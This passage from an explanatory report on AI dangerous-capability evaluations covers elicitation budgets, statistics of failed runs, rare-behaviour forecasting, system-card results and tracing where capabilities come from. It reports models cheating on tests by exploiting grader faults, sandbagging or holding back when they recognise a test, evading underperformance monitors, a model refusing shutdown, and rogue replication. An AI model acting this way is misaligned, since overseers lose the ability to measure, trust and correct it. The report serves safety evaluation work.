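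Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that a password is a simple switch, whereas real models may hide abilities for more complicated reasons. To check whether fine-tuning had hidden the abilities only superficially, they trained tiny networks with the password from the start. Unlocking these networks' abilities took two to four times as many examples, but still only a small number.

The results support fine-tuning as a standard part of elicitation when good examples are available. They are less reassuring about abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write good examples of them. They also cast doubt on some past tests. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for weapons-related and cyber capabilities after fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier version of Claude. If those examples were much worse than what Claude 3 could produce, the tests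 may have missed some of its ability. When even good elicitation finds nothing, what a developer may conclude depends on further evidence.

### How much effort is comparable to an attacker's

A common objection to heavy elicitation is that few ordinary users would build a scaffold, fine-tune a model and pay for hundreds of long attempts. A result that requires all of this overstates what most users can do, and a developer that acts on it may restrict a useful model unnecessarily.

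The objection is correct about ordinary users, but a developer has to consider other people too. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results at both high and low budgets, to show what a well-funded group could achieve and what people with few resources could do. A developer can choose its methods to fit each threat.

| Threat | What the attacker can do | Elicitation to match |
|---|---|---|
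| A novice using a public product | Write prompts and copy published ways around the safeguards | The product with its safeguards on, ordinary prompts and the best published tricks |
| A skilled group with paid access | Build a scaffold, make thousands of attempts and use any fine-tuning service on offer | The best available scaffold, large budgets and the same fine-tuning |
| Anyone who has the weights | Remove refusals and train the model further | A variant that doesn't refuse, fine-tuned on the task, with a margin for later methods |
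| The model acting by itself inside the company | Use any tools, time and other agents it can reach | Realistic access in an isolated copy of the company's systems, long runs and groups of agents |

Some attackers can spend more than the evaluators, so the developer has to extrapolate from the measured results. Suppose evaluators can afford $50 per attempt and a criminal group could afford $800, four doublings more. If each doubling adds five percentage points, the developer should treat a measured success rate of 10% as 30%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 75% for a policy of extending elicitation to the resources available to likely attackers. The developer lost marks partly because it didn't state what resources it assumed they had, so outsiders couldn't judge whether its elicitation was thorough enough.

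The gap between what ordinary and expert users can get a model to do also shrinks as scaffolds spread and prices fall. If the price of computing halved every year, an attempt that costs $800 today would cost $100 in three years. A developer that controls access can start with test results that reflect what current users can do, then retest as methods and prices change.

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should rely on the results for a variant that doesn't refuse requests and has been fine-tuned for particular attacks.

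## Ruling a capability out

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests alone can't establish that a model lacks a capability. Suppose evaluators remove a model's refusals, fine-tune it on good examples and give it tools and a large budget, and it still fails to write a working exploit. A better prompt, scaffold or round of training might have let it succeed, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best one. The failure therefore doesn't set an upper bound on the model's capability, although a success would have set a lower bound.

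OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Treating the first result as the model's limit would have underestimated its ability by a factor of 20.

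How fully evaluators need to measure a model's abilities depends on the threat. To assess misuse, they only need to get more out of the model than any attacker could, and they have some advantages, such as access to versions that don't refuse. They lose these advantages if someone steals or publishes the weights, and attackers working for a government may get as much out of the model anyway. A model acting by itself is harder to assess, because it might use abilities that no evaluator managed to draw out.

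### What zero successes show

Even with perfect elicitation, a model might fail every run by chance. If it succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 30 runs, this gives a success rate of 9.5%. An attacker who made 100 attempts with a model that had this success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once.

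| Runs, all failed | Highest success rate at 95% confidence | Attacker's chance in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limits. To show that an attacker has less than a 10% chance of succeeding, evaluators need about 28 failed runs for every attempt the attacker might make. If the attacker could make 1,000 attempts and each run costs $10, testing one task costs about $280,000.

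Counting runs can also overstate the evidence. If the 30 runs were three attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model either can or can't do each task, the repeats add almost nothing. Even if the model fails all ten tasks, it might still be able to do up to 26% of similar ones. These limits apply only to the set-up that the evaluators used. More runs with GPT-4 Turbo's first scaffold would not have shown what it could do with the second.

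### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A company may answer billions of requests a day, while its tests usually contain hundreds or thousands. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to bridge this gap by measuring how close each test query came to producing a harmful answer, even if it never did. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each query produces the behaviour. Evaluators can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular answer, or run the query many times.
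2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit the curve −ln Q(n) = cn^(−k) to them. Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, and c and k are positive constants.
4. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected in real use.

The curve has the same form as the one OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's programming ability, with the number of queries in place of training computation. Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The left side of the equation falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Lowering it by another quarter for each of the next two tenfold steps gives 3.9, so one query in 100,000 should have at least a 2% chance.

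Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. That is useful but coarse, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Across all their set-ups for this test, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

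Small risks can add up over many queries. If each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

The method assumes that real users' queries resemble the test queries, but attackers change their approach when one fails. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand, so a forecast for billions of queries would go well beyond their evidence. Their misuse experiments mostly concerned information that developers had trained the models to withhold, so they tested safeguards more than capabilities. Evaluators could apply the same idea to a difficult task by measuring how close each attempt came to succeeding, but they would first have to check that the curve still fits.

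### What can support a negative claim

Barnett and Thiergart say that a failed test is not strong evidence "on its own" that a model lacks a capability. Its strength depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance that its model can carry out a certain attack. If a weak test would miss the capability 60% of the time, a failure lowers that chance only to 13%. If a test with thorough elicitation would miss it 10% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 2.4%. If the model also fails much easier tasks, and a capable model would produce all these results only 1% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.25%.

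The weak point in ruling out a capability is that evaluators mostly have to guess how often their tests miss one that is present. The experiments with password-locked models come closest to measuring this rate, but a developer can't be sure that abilities are hidden in its own model in the same way.

A model's failure on tasks much easier than the dangerous one is persuasive evidence that it lacks the capability, because better elicitation would have to close a large gap. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It judged the model low-risk for automating AI research and for "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside human control. Even the top of the range would have to grow about sevenfold to reach a 40-hour week, and automating research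 presumably involves much longer projects. But AISI found a gap of about the same size on cyber tasks just by raising the token budget, so the argument also needs strong elicitation on the easier tasks.

With a safety buffer, the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability also covers later versions of the model and better scaffolds. This works only if warning signs reliably come before the capability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that one underlying improvement may produce both together, leaving no time to respond. A model that narrowly fails every part of a task might also learn what it lacks from material it reads while working. A narrow failure therefore supports the claim much less than a failure by a wide margin does.

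### Tests that models have outgrown

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from early 2025, described how companies had justified releases by pointing to low scores on dangerous tasks. In the article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that these "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Low scores were already becoming rare. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about fixing laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. Shlegeris's prediction largely held in biology. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added precautionary safeguards against biological weapons in 2025.

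A high score on a quiz doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer use that quiz to argue that it is safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how few usable tests may remain. The company used four tests to check whether Astra had reached OpenAI's "High" threshold, the ability to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Because Astra refused many questions, OpenAI also calculated a cautious score that counts every refusal as a success.

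| Test | Level that suggests High capability | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Only the test on published protocols supports ruling the capability out, because Astra stayed below the level even on the cautious count. On the multiple-choice test, the conclusion depends entirely on how evaluators treat refusals. OpenAI is considering retiring this test and the one on unpublished protocols because models may now be too capable for them.

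OpenAI had better evidence that Astra was below its "Critical" threshold, which covers models that can help experts create new threats or can complete the whole process without people. Astra scored below the warning level on all four current tests, which use harmless or tightly restricted prediction tasks. OpenAI reasons that a model that does badly on one of these constrained problems probably can't do open-ended design. This is again the argument from easier tasks, and it is reasonable. But the warning levels are provisional, and on one test, predicting which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528, fairly close to the warning level of 0.600.

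Evaluators should also be suspicious of a surprisingly low score. On an older test of protein binding, Astra scored zero, while the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI has retired that test, partly because some earlier checkpoints had used the name of a variable in the test software to infer how many answers were correct.

### A trial too small to rule out a doubling

Developers can go beyond quizzes and measure uplift directly, but the result may still leave much uncertain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial with 153 novices mentioned earlier. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters, while the other half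 had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that these figures are compatible with AI help cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it 2.6-fold, so they don't establish that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI help and 40% with it. Given the rate they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

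After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI help also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The combined analysis is more informative than nine successes, but it deserves less weight than if the researchers had planned it in advance. Together, the results make a tenfold increase in novices' chance of success very unlikely with those models. They don't rule out a doubling, and a developer would have to decide whether that is enough to matter.

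Hong and colleagues caution against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. Many participants may not have used the models as effectively as possible, and 40% of those with AI help never uploaded an image for the models to examine. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had frequently given wrong advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Wrong advice was therefore an obstacle alongside the novices' lack of practical skill, and newer models may have partly removed it. But people can still fail at an experiment even with accurate advice, so only a new trial could show how much the improvement matters.

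### One model, three time horizons

A test can also be inconclusive because the model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra. The model exploited faults in the test software or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

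| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheats, like one that refuses, hasn't tried to do the task as intended, so counting the attempt as a failure doesn't show that an honest attempt would fail. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks METR most needed. The tasks also take people about a day at most, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so the two larger figures are extrapolations.

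In the earlier example, a developer with a 40-hour threshold had to act when a test showed about 17 hours. That developer would have carried on under METR's usual rule, but its model would already have passed the threshold under either of the other two rules.

METR called none of the figures robust, but concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion is plausible, but it has much weaker support than the one about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A trend shows what to expect of a typical new model, but the test was meant to find out whether this one was an exception.

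### OpenAI's decision about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. A model meets this threshold in either of two ways:

- it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

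OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based this judgment on expert assessments and on tests from the previous few days. Without waiting for more evidence, the company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent.

Astra scored 100% on *ExploitBench*, but OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 flaws that had become public more recently. In tests on this set, Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

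OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, without giving it ideas or directions. It broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It took full control of the operating system from an ordinary account within 12 hours. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. The company released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards.

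The outside evidence was less clear. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's results may differ from OpenAI's because of elicitation. OpenAI ran Astra at its highest reasoning setting with web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular reported testing without internet access. The two companies may also have defined "hardened" differently.

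OpenAI's successes show that Astra can defeat at least some well-protected systems, despite the failures in Irregular's tests. Those failures still matter because the threshold is "many" such systems. OpenAI's expert tests covered only a browser and an operating system, so the designation still required judgment.

### Acting on doubt

OpenAI had acted on uncertain evidence before. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it described how it was strengthening safeguards and testing. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It still calls Astra's High designation in biology precautionary and says laboratory studies may change that designation.

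The doubt about Astra's cyber capabilities lasted 25 days, while the doubt about biology has lasted more than a year. Evaluators can run an exploit and see whether it works, but a laboratory trial takes months and may still be too small to settle the question. The longer the doubt lasts, the more precautions can cost. In the earlier example, the expected loss was $10 billion and precautions cost a single $50 million. If they instead cost $20 million a week and tests settle the matter in four weeks, the total is $80 million, which is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds 0.8%. If the doubt lasts two years, the total is about $2.1 billion, and the chance has to exceed 21%. A developer that takes precautions while in doubt should therefore also pay for studies that could resolve it.

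Safety precautions also affect ordinary users. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that its new checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, so other defenders had to wait.

Still, acting on doubt was the better choice for Astra, because the pause was short and reversible, and further tests soon confirmed the concern. The case for a precaution with no planned end is weaker. Once models are too capable for the tests to rule a capability out, a developer can't rule it out for any later model either, and a precautionary label that applies to every new model no longer helps anyone tell them apart.

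### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may do worse than it could. That one cause could produce every failure, so the failures are no longer independent and the calculation for 30 failed runs doesn't apply. In the earlier example, failing a thorough test lowered the chance that a model had a dangerous capability from 20% to 2.4%. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that a capable model would hold back throughout the test. The same failure would then lower the chance only to 8.5%, and no number of further failed runs could bring it below 7%. Successes don't have this problem, because a working exploit shows that the model can produce one.

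Models now often mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5's figure at the high setting was 27.7%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. How often a model makes these remarks depends heavily on the test. When OpenAI had Astra continue copies of real internal coding tasks, only 9.6% of its transcripts contained them, up from 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

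These percentages don't measure how often a model holds back. A model can suspect a test and still do its best, and both sets of figures come from tests of behaviour, not capability. But a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is less informative than its predecessor's. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, Astra could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect this, but that doesn't show that it underperforms without instructions.

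Evaluators can make tests more like real work, fine-tune the model on good examples, and compare its results on dangerous tasks with those on harmless tasks that need similar skills. A model that repairs difficult memory errors but fails at the simplest exploit deserves further investigation. A lack of warning signs isn't necessarily reassuring. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if later models show far fewer faults, since those models may have learned to avoid detection.

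## Tracing where a capability came from

When tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, its developer can add safeguards to that model. The developer is probably also planning the next model, and whether it can keep the capability out of that one depends on where the capability came from. There are four main possible sources.

| Possible source | Evidence that would point to it | What the developer could do next time |
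|---|---|---|
| Particular training data | The capability disappears when the developer removes that data, but not when it removes the same amount of other text | Filter the data out |
| Scale (a larger model, more data or more computation) | The capability appears when the developer changes only the scale | Prepare safeguards before training a model of that size |
| Reinforcement learning on related tasks | The capability appears during that training, and doesn't appear without those tasks | Drop or change the tasks |
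| Transfer from general skills | The capability improves along with skills such as ordinary programming, even without related data or tasks | Rely on safeguards and limits on access, because a model without the general skills would be of little use |

A capability can also depend on a combination of sources. Suppose a developer trains four versions of a model. The version with neither security text nor reinforcement learning on code writes a working exploit in 1% of attempts. With only the text it succeeds in 2%, with only the reinforcement learning in 3%, and with both in 70%. Taking the text out of the full version lowers the success rate by 67 percentage points and taking out the reinforcement learning lowers it by 68, although the two together added only 69. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of the capability came from each. The developer has learned, more usefully, that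 removing either one would eliminate most of the capability.

### Removing data and retraining

The most direct way to find out whether certain data caused a capability is to train the model again without that data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biological knowledge related to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens.

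The filter searched for technical terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers on worrying subjects. The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. In other versions, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents, and those it classified as harmless were kept. Every version added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

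The researchers then asked questions with four possible answers, so random guessing would score 25%. When the models had to rate each answer separately, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the strictly filtered one 24%, no better than guessing. When they could see all four options together, the scores were 43% and 35%. Some of those correct answers may have been clever guesses, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original set of questions, and the researchers had removed many of the easily guessed questions but perhaps not all. Filtering hardly changed the average score on four general tests (56.1% unfiltered and 55.5% filtered).

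Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain this result, because the researchers tried four combinations of filters and all four models scored between 24% and 27% when they rated answers separately. One combination removed only 5% of the documents in the final stage, instead of 9%, and worked about as well, which suggests that removing the relevant text mattered more than the amount removed.

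The filtered models could still understand and apply biological information that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from the abstracts of papers. When they put the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore recover some of the facts that filtering had removed.

Further training was much less effective at restoring the knowledge. The filtered models largely resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the researchers had removed. In the password experiments described earlier, a few hundred good examples or fewer usually restored most of a hidden ability. The difference is good evidence that the filtered models had never learned the facts, rather than learned and concealed them. But this resistance may not be permanent, since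 each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and none of the defences the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

The researchers added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, expecting this to suppress the knowledge further, but fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions. Comparing scores can therefore mislead anyone tracing a capability, because a score can rise after a change in the data even if the model has learned nothing true about the subject.

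O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text. Writing exploits doesn't clearly belong to either group. It requires some specialised facts, but also a detailed understanding of how programs use memory, which a model can learn from a lot of ordinary code and documentation. Filtering all of that out would probably make the model worse at programming.

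The other obstacle is cost, since a developer can't afford to retrain a frontier model for every set of documents it suspects. It can run the experiment on small models instead, but then it has to assume that large ones learn the capability in the same way. It can also repeat training only from a checkpoint saved before the model saw the suspect documents, this time leaving them out.

### Estimating the influence of each passage

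Before removing anything, the developer needs to know which data to suspect. Influence functions are a way of estimating how a model would change if its training data contained an extra copy of a certain passage, without training it again. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights. The basic formula is:

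influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here L is the model's loss on the passage, and f is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer under investigation. ∇ denotes how fast each changes as the weights change. H describes how sharply the loss on all the training data curves upward as the weights move, so when H is large, even a small move can raise that loss substantially.

For example, a model might have a single weight and 1,000 training passages. Raising the weight lowers the loss on one passage at a rate of 2 and raises f at a rate of 3, and H is 4. The passage's influence is 3 × 2 / 4, or 1.5. An extra copy of the passage would raise f by about 1.5 / 1,000, which makes the answer 0.15% more probable.

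In a real model, H has an entry for every pair of weights, far too many to calculate, so the researchers used an approximation that treats each layer separately. They still had to calculate ∇L for every passage they wanted to check. Doing this for all the pretraining data would cost about as much as pretraining, or millions of dollars, and a simple search would repeat the whole calculation for each new answer. To save money, they tried checking only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the answer, though this misses passages that express a similar idea in other words. They also tried investigating dozens of answers at once, so that they needed only one calculation per passage for all of them. Even then, they could search only a fraction of the data.

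Grosse and colleagues investigated a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and wrote that it wanted to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the training passages that most influenced the reply shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, talks to crew members who are about to leave it behind. Another described a man close to death in a desert. The larger model had apparently generalised from stories about survival and farewell. The researchers concluded that this kind of role-playing comes mainly from imitation rather than sophisticated planning.

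When larger models wrote programs or solved mathematical problems, they also drew on passages that were related in more abstract ways. For typical answers, the influence was spread over many passages, which makes the method less practical for preventing a capability. If 100,000 passages contributed about equally to a capability, deleting the 100 that ranked highest would remove only about 0.1% of the total influence.

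A more basic problem is that the formula estimates the effect of a small change near the finished weights. Grosse and colleagues expected it to miss larger reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, and the abrupt capabilities discussed earlier may depend on such changes. The researchers also analysed only pretraining, so their results don't cover what an assistant learns in later training.

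Barez and colleagues also describe a simpler form of attribution, which looks for stretches of a model's output that appear word for word in its training data. A match may show that the model copied an exploit, but if the exploit is original, the lack of a match doesn't show where it came from. Both methods are best for listing possible sources, which the developer can then test by removing them from the training data.

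### Testing before and after each stage

A developer can find out when a capability appeared by giving the same tasks to the checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. Every checkpoint needs the same tools, amount of compute and number of attempts, as well as elicitation methods suited to it. Otherwise, if a model that has only been pretrained doesn't answer questions directly, an evaluator might assume it lacks the capability and wrongly conclude that the next stage created it. Comparing internal features between checkpoints can provide further clues.

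The number of attempts can reverse the result. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a public model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. They counted a problem as solved if any of the model's attempts gave the right answer.

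| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on new problems when the model had one attempt at each, but with 256 attempts, the trained model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems than the model it started from. Most of the useful learning came early. After step 150, the one-attempt success rate rose another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones.

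The two models' curves cross because training makes the model favor approaches that already work fairly often. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate per attempt rises from 5% to 30%. But it can't solve more than half the problems however many attempts it makes, whereas the original model solves more than half on average after 14 attempts and nearly all after 100. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where training increased both the number of problems the model almost always solved and the number it never solved.

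A model can lose the ability to solve the second problem because reinforcement learning needs successes to reward. Yue and colleagues gave the model eight attempts at each problem per round. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in about two-thirds of rounds, while training on other problems makes different kinds of answer more likely.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

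Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. On a competition with 30 problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the original had not. The original model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but the researchers checked this for only two problems.

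Lucky guesses could explain some of the original model's successes in mathematics, because faulty reasoning can still lead to the right answer. The researchers read the model's solutions to 25 easier problems that it rarely got right and, for 24 of them, found at least one solution with sound reasoning. Guessing is much less likely to succeed in programming, because a program has to pass every test.

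Post-training can give a model new abilities. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model outperformed its original version, however many attempts each was given. A developer that sees a capability appear in post-training should therefore check whether the training included such solutions before crediting reinforcement learning.

Their results may not apply to the training of leading models. The main experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion weights, which answered each problem in one go and could not run something, see the result and try again. The researchers suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. When they increased the number of attempts per problem in training from 8 to 32, the trained model did slightly better if allowed many attempts, but the original model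 still overtook it.

*Curriculum* reinforcement learning, in which the model's tasks follow a planned order, often from easy to hard, might get around the shortage of successes. If a model almost never solves a problem, practice on easier versions could raise its success rate until the hard problem becomes learnable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond the one it started from. If a curriculum creates abilities, the trained model should keep its lead on problems it has not seen in training, even when both models get hundreds of attempts, the comparison in which Yue and colleagues' models fell behind.

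Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* requires a certain success rate, so by its definition a model that goes from one success in 256 attempts to one in two has gained a capability. Yue and colleagues count a problem as within a model's reach if the model solves it even once. Their definition suits exploits, because an attacker can check each one by running it. Reliability matters more for laboratory protocols, which are harder to check.

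Greater reliability on short steps can also amount to a new ability on long tasks. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on each step from 50% to 95%. Given five attempts at a single step, the original model almost matches the trained one. On a task that requires 20 successful steps in a row, the trained model succeeds 36% of the time and the original about once in a million attempts. Sampling the original 256 or even 1,000 times would be very unlikely to produce a success. Both sides could therefore be right, because reinforcement learning could add little to what a model can do in one step but a great deal to what it can do over a long task.

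### Where Mythos Preview's cyber ability came from

Carlini and colleagues credited Mythos Preview's cyber ability to general improvements and wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for it. Outside observers have suggested instead that the model went through serious reinforcement learning on cyber attack and defence. Such training would have been practical, because there is plenty of software to attack in isolation and a program can check whether an exploit works, which is far easier than writing one. But this does not show that Anthropic trained the model this way.

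The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| What to examine | If general improvements produced the ability | If training on cyber tasks produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Success at exploits rises along with ordinary programming, including in periods without cyber tasks | Success rises mainly while the model trains on cyber tasks |
| A version trained without cyber tasks | It keeps most of the ability | It loses most of the ability but remains a good programmer |
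| Unfamiliar kinds of attack | The model does about as well as its programming would suggest | The model is strongest on attacks that resemble its training tasks |
| Smaller models given similar cyber training | They gain little unless they are already good programmers | They gain a lot |

The published results fit either explanation. The model's greater skill at repairing flaws could come from better programming in general or from training on attack and defence together.

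Exploit writing improved much more than the easier stages of an attack. In the test on roughly 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 caused around 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, and Mythos Preview caused 595. At the highest level, the count rose from zero to ten. Specialised training could explain a jump like this, but so could general improvements. If an exploit takes 20 steps and the model's accuracy on each step rises from 79% to 98.4%, its success rate rises from about 1% to 72%, which is roughly the change in the Firefox test.

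Both explanations could also be partly true, because "explicitly" can be interpreted in different ways. Suppose a developer trained a model to find and repair memory errors, and rewarded it for showing that each error was real. Its staff could honestly say they never trained it to write exploits, while an outsider could reasonably call the same exercises cyber training. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to specify which kinds of security tasks the training included and how it rewarded the model for them.

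Outsiders can't decide between the explanations by comparing finished models such as Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which are too few to show when the skill formed. Outside researchers could train a public model on cyber tasks and measure how much it improves. A large improvement would show that such training is sufficient, but Anthropic's model could still have acquired the skill another way. Comparing Mythos Preview with other companies' models that program equally well would also be inconclusive unless those companies disclose their training tasks.

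The answer matters for other developers as well as Anthropic. If cyber training was responsible, a company could leave it out and still sell a strong programming model, though others could add the dangerous skill to a model with published weights. If general improvements were enough, every company that makes its models much better at programming should expect them to become better at exploits too, even if it doesn't want them to.

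Anthropic could learn a lot from checkpoints if it saved enough of them. Running the 250-trial Firefox test on ten checkpoints would take 2,500 trials. If success rose steeply between two of them while the model was training on security tasks, the company could return to the earlier checkpoint, replace those tasks with ordinary programming and train to the same point again. It should do this several times if it can afford to, since the same training can produce a skill in one run and not in another.

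## Judging a developer's claim to know its model

Few people outside an AI company can repeat its tests. A customer, official or journalist usually has only the system card, and must judge from it how well the company knows what its model can do. The questions below are a starting point.

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
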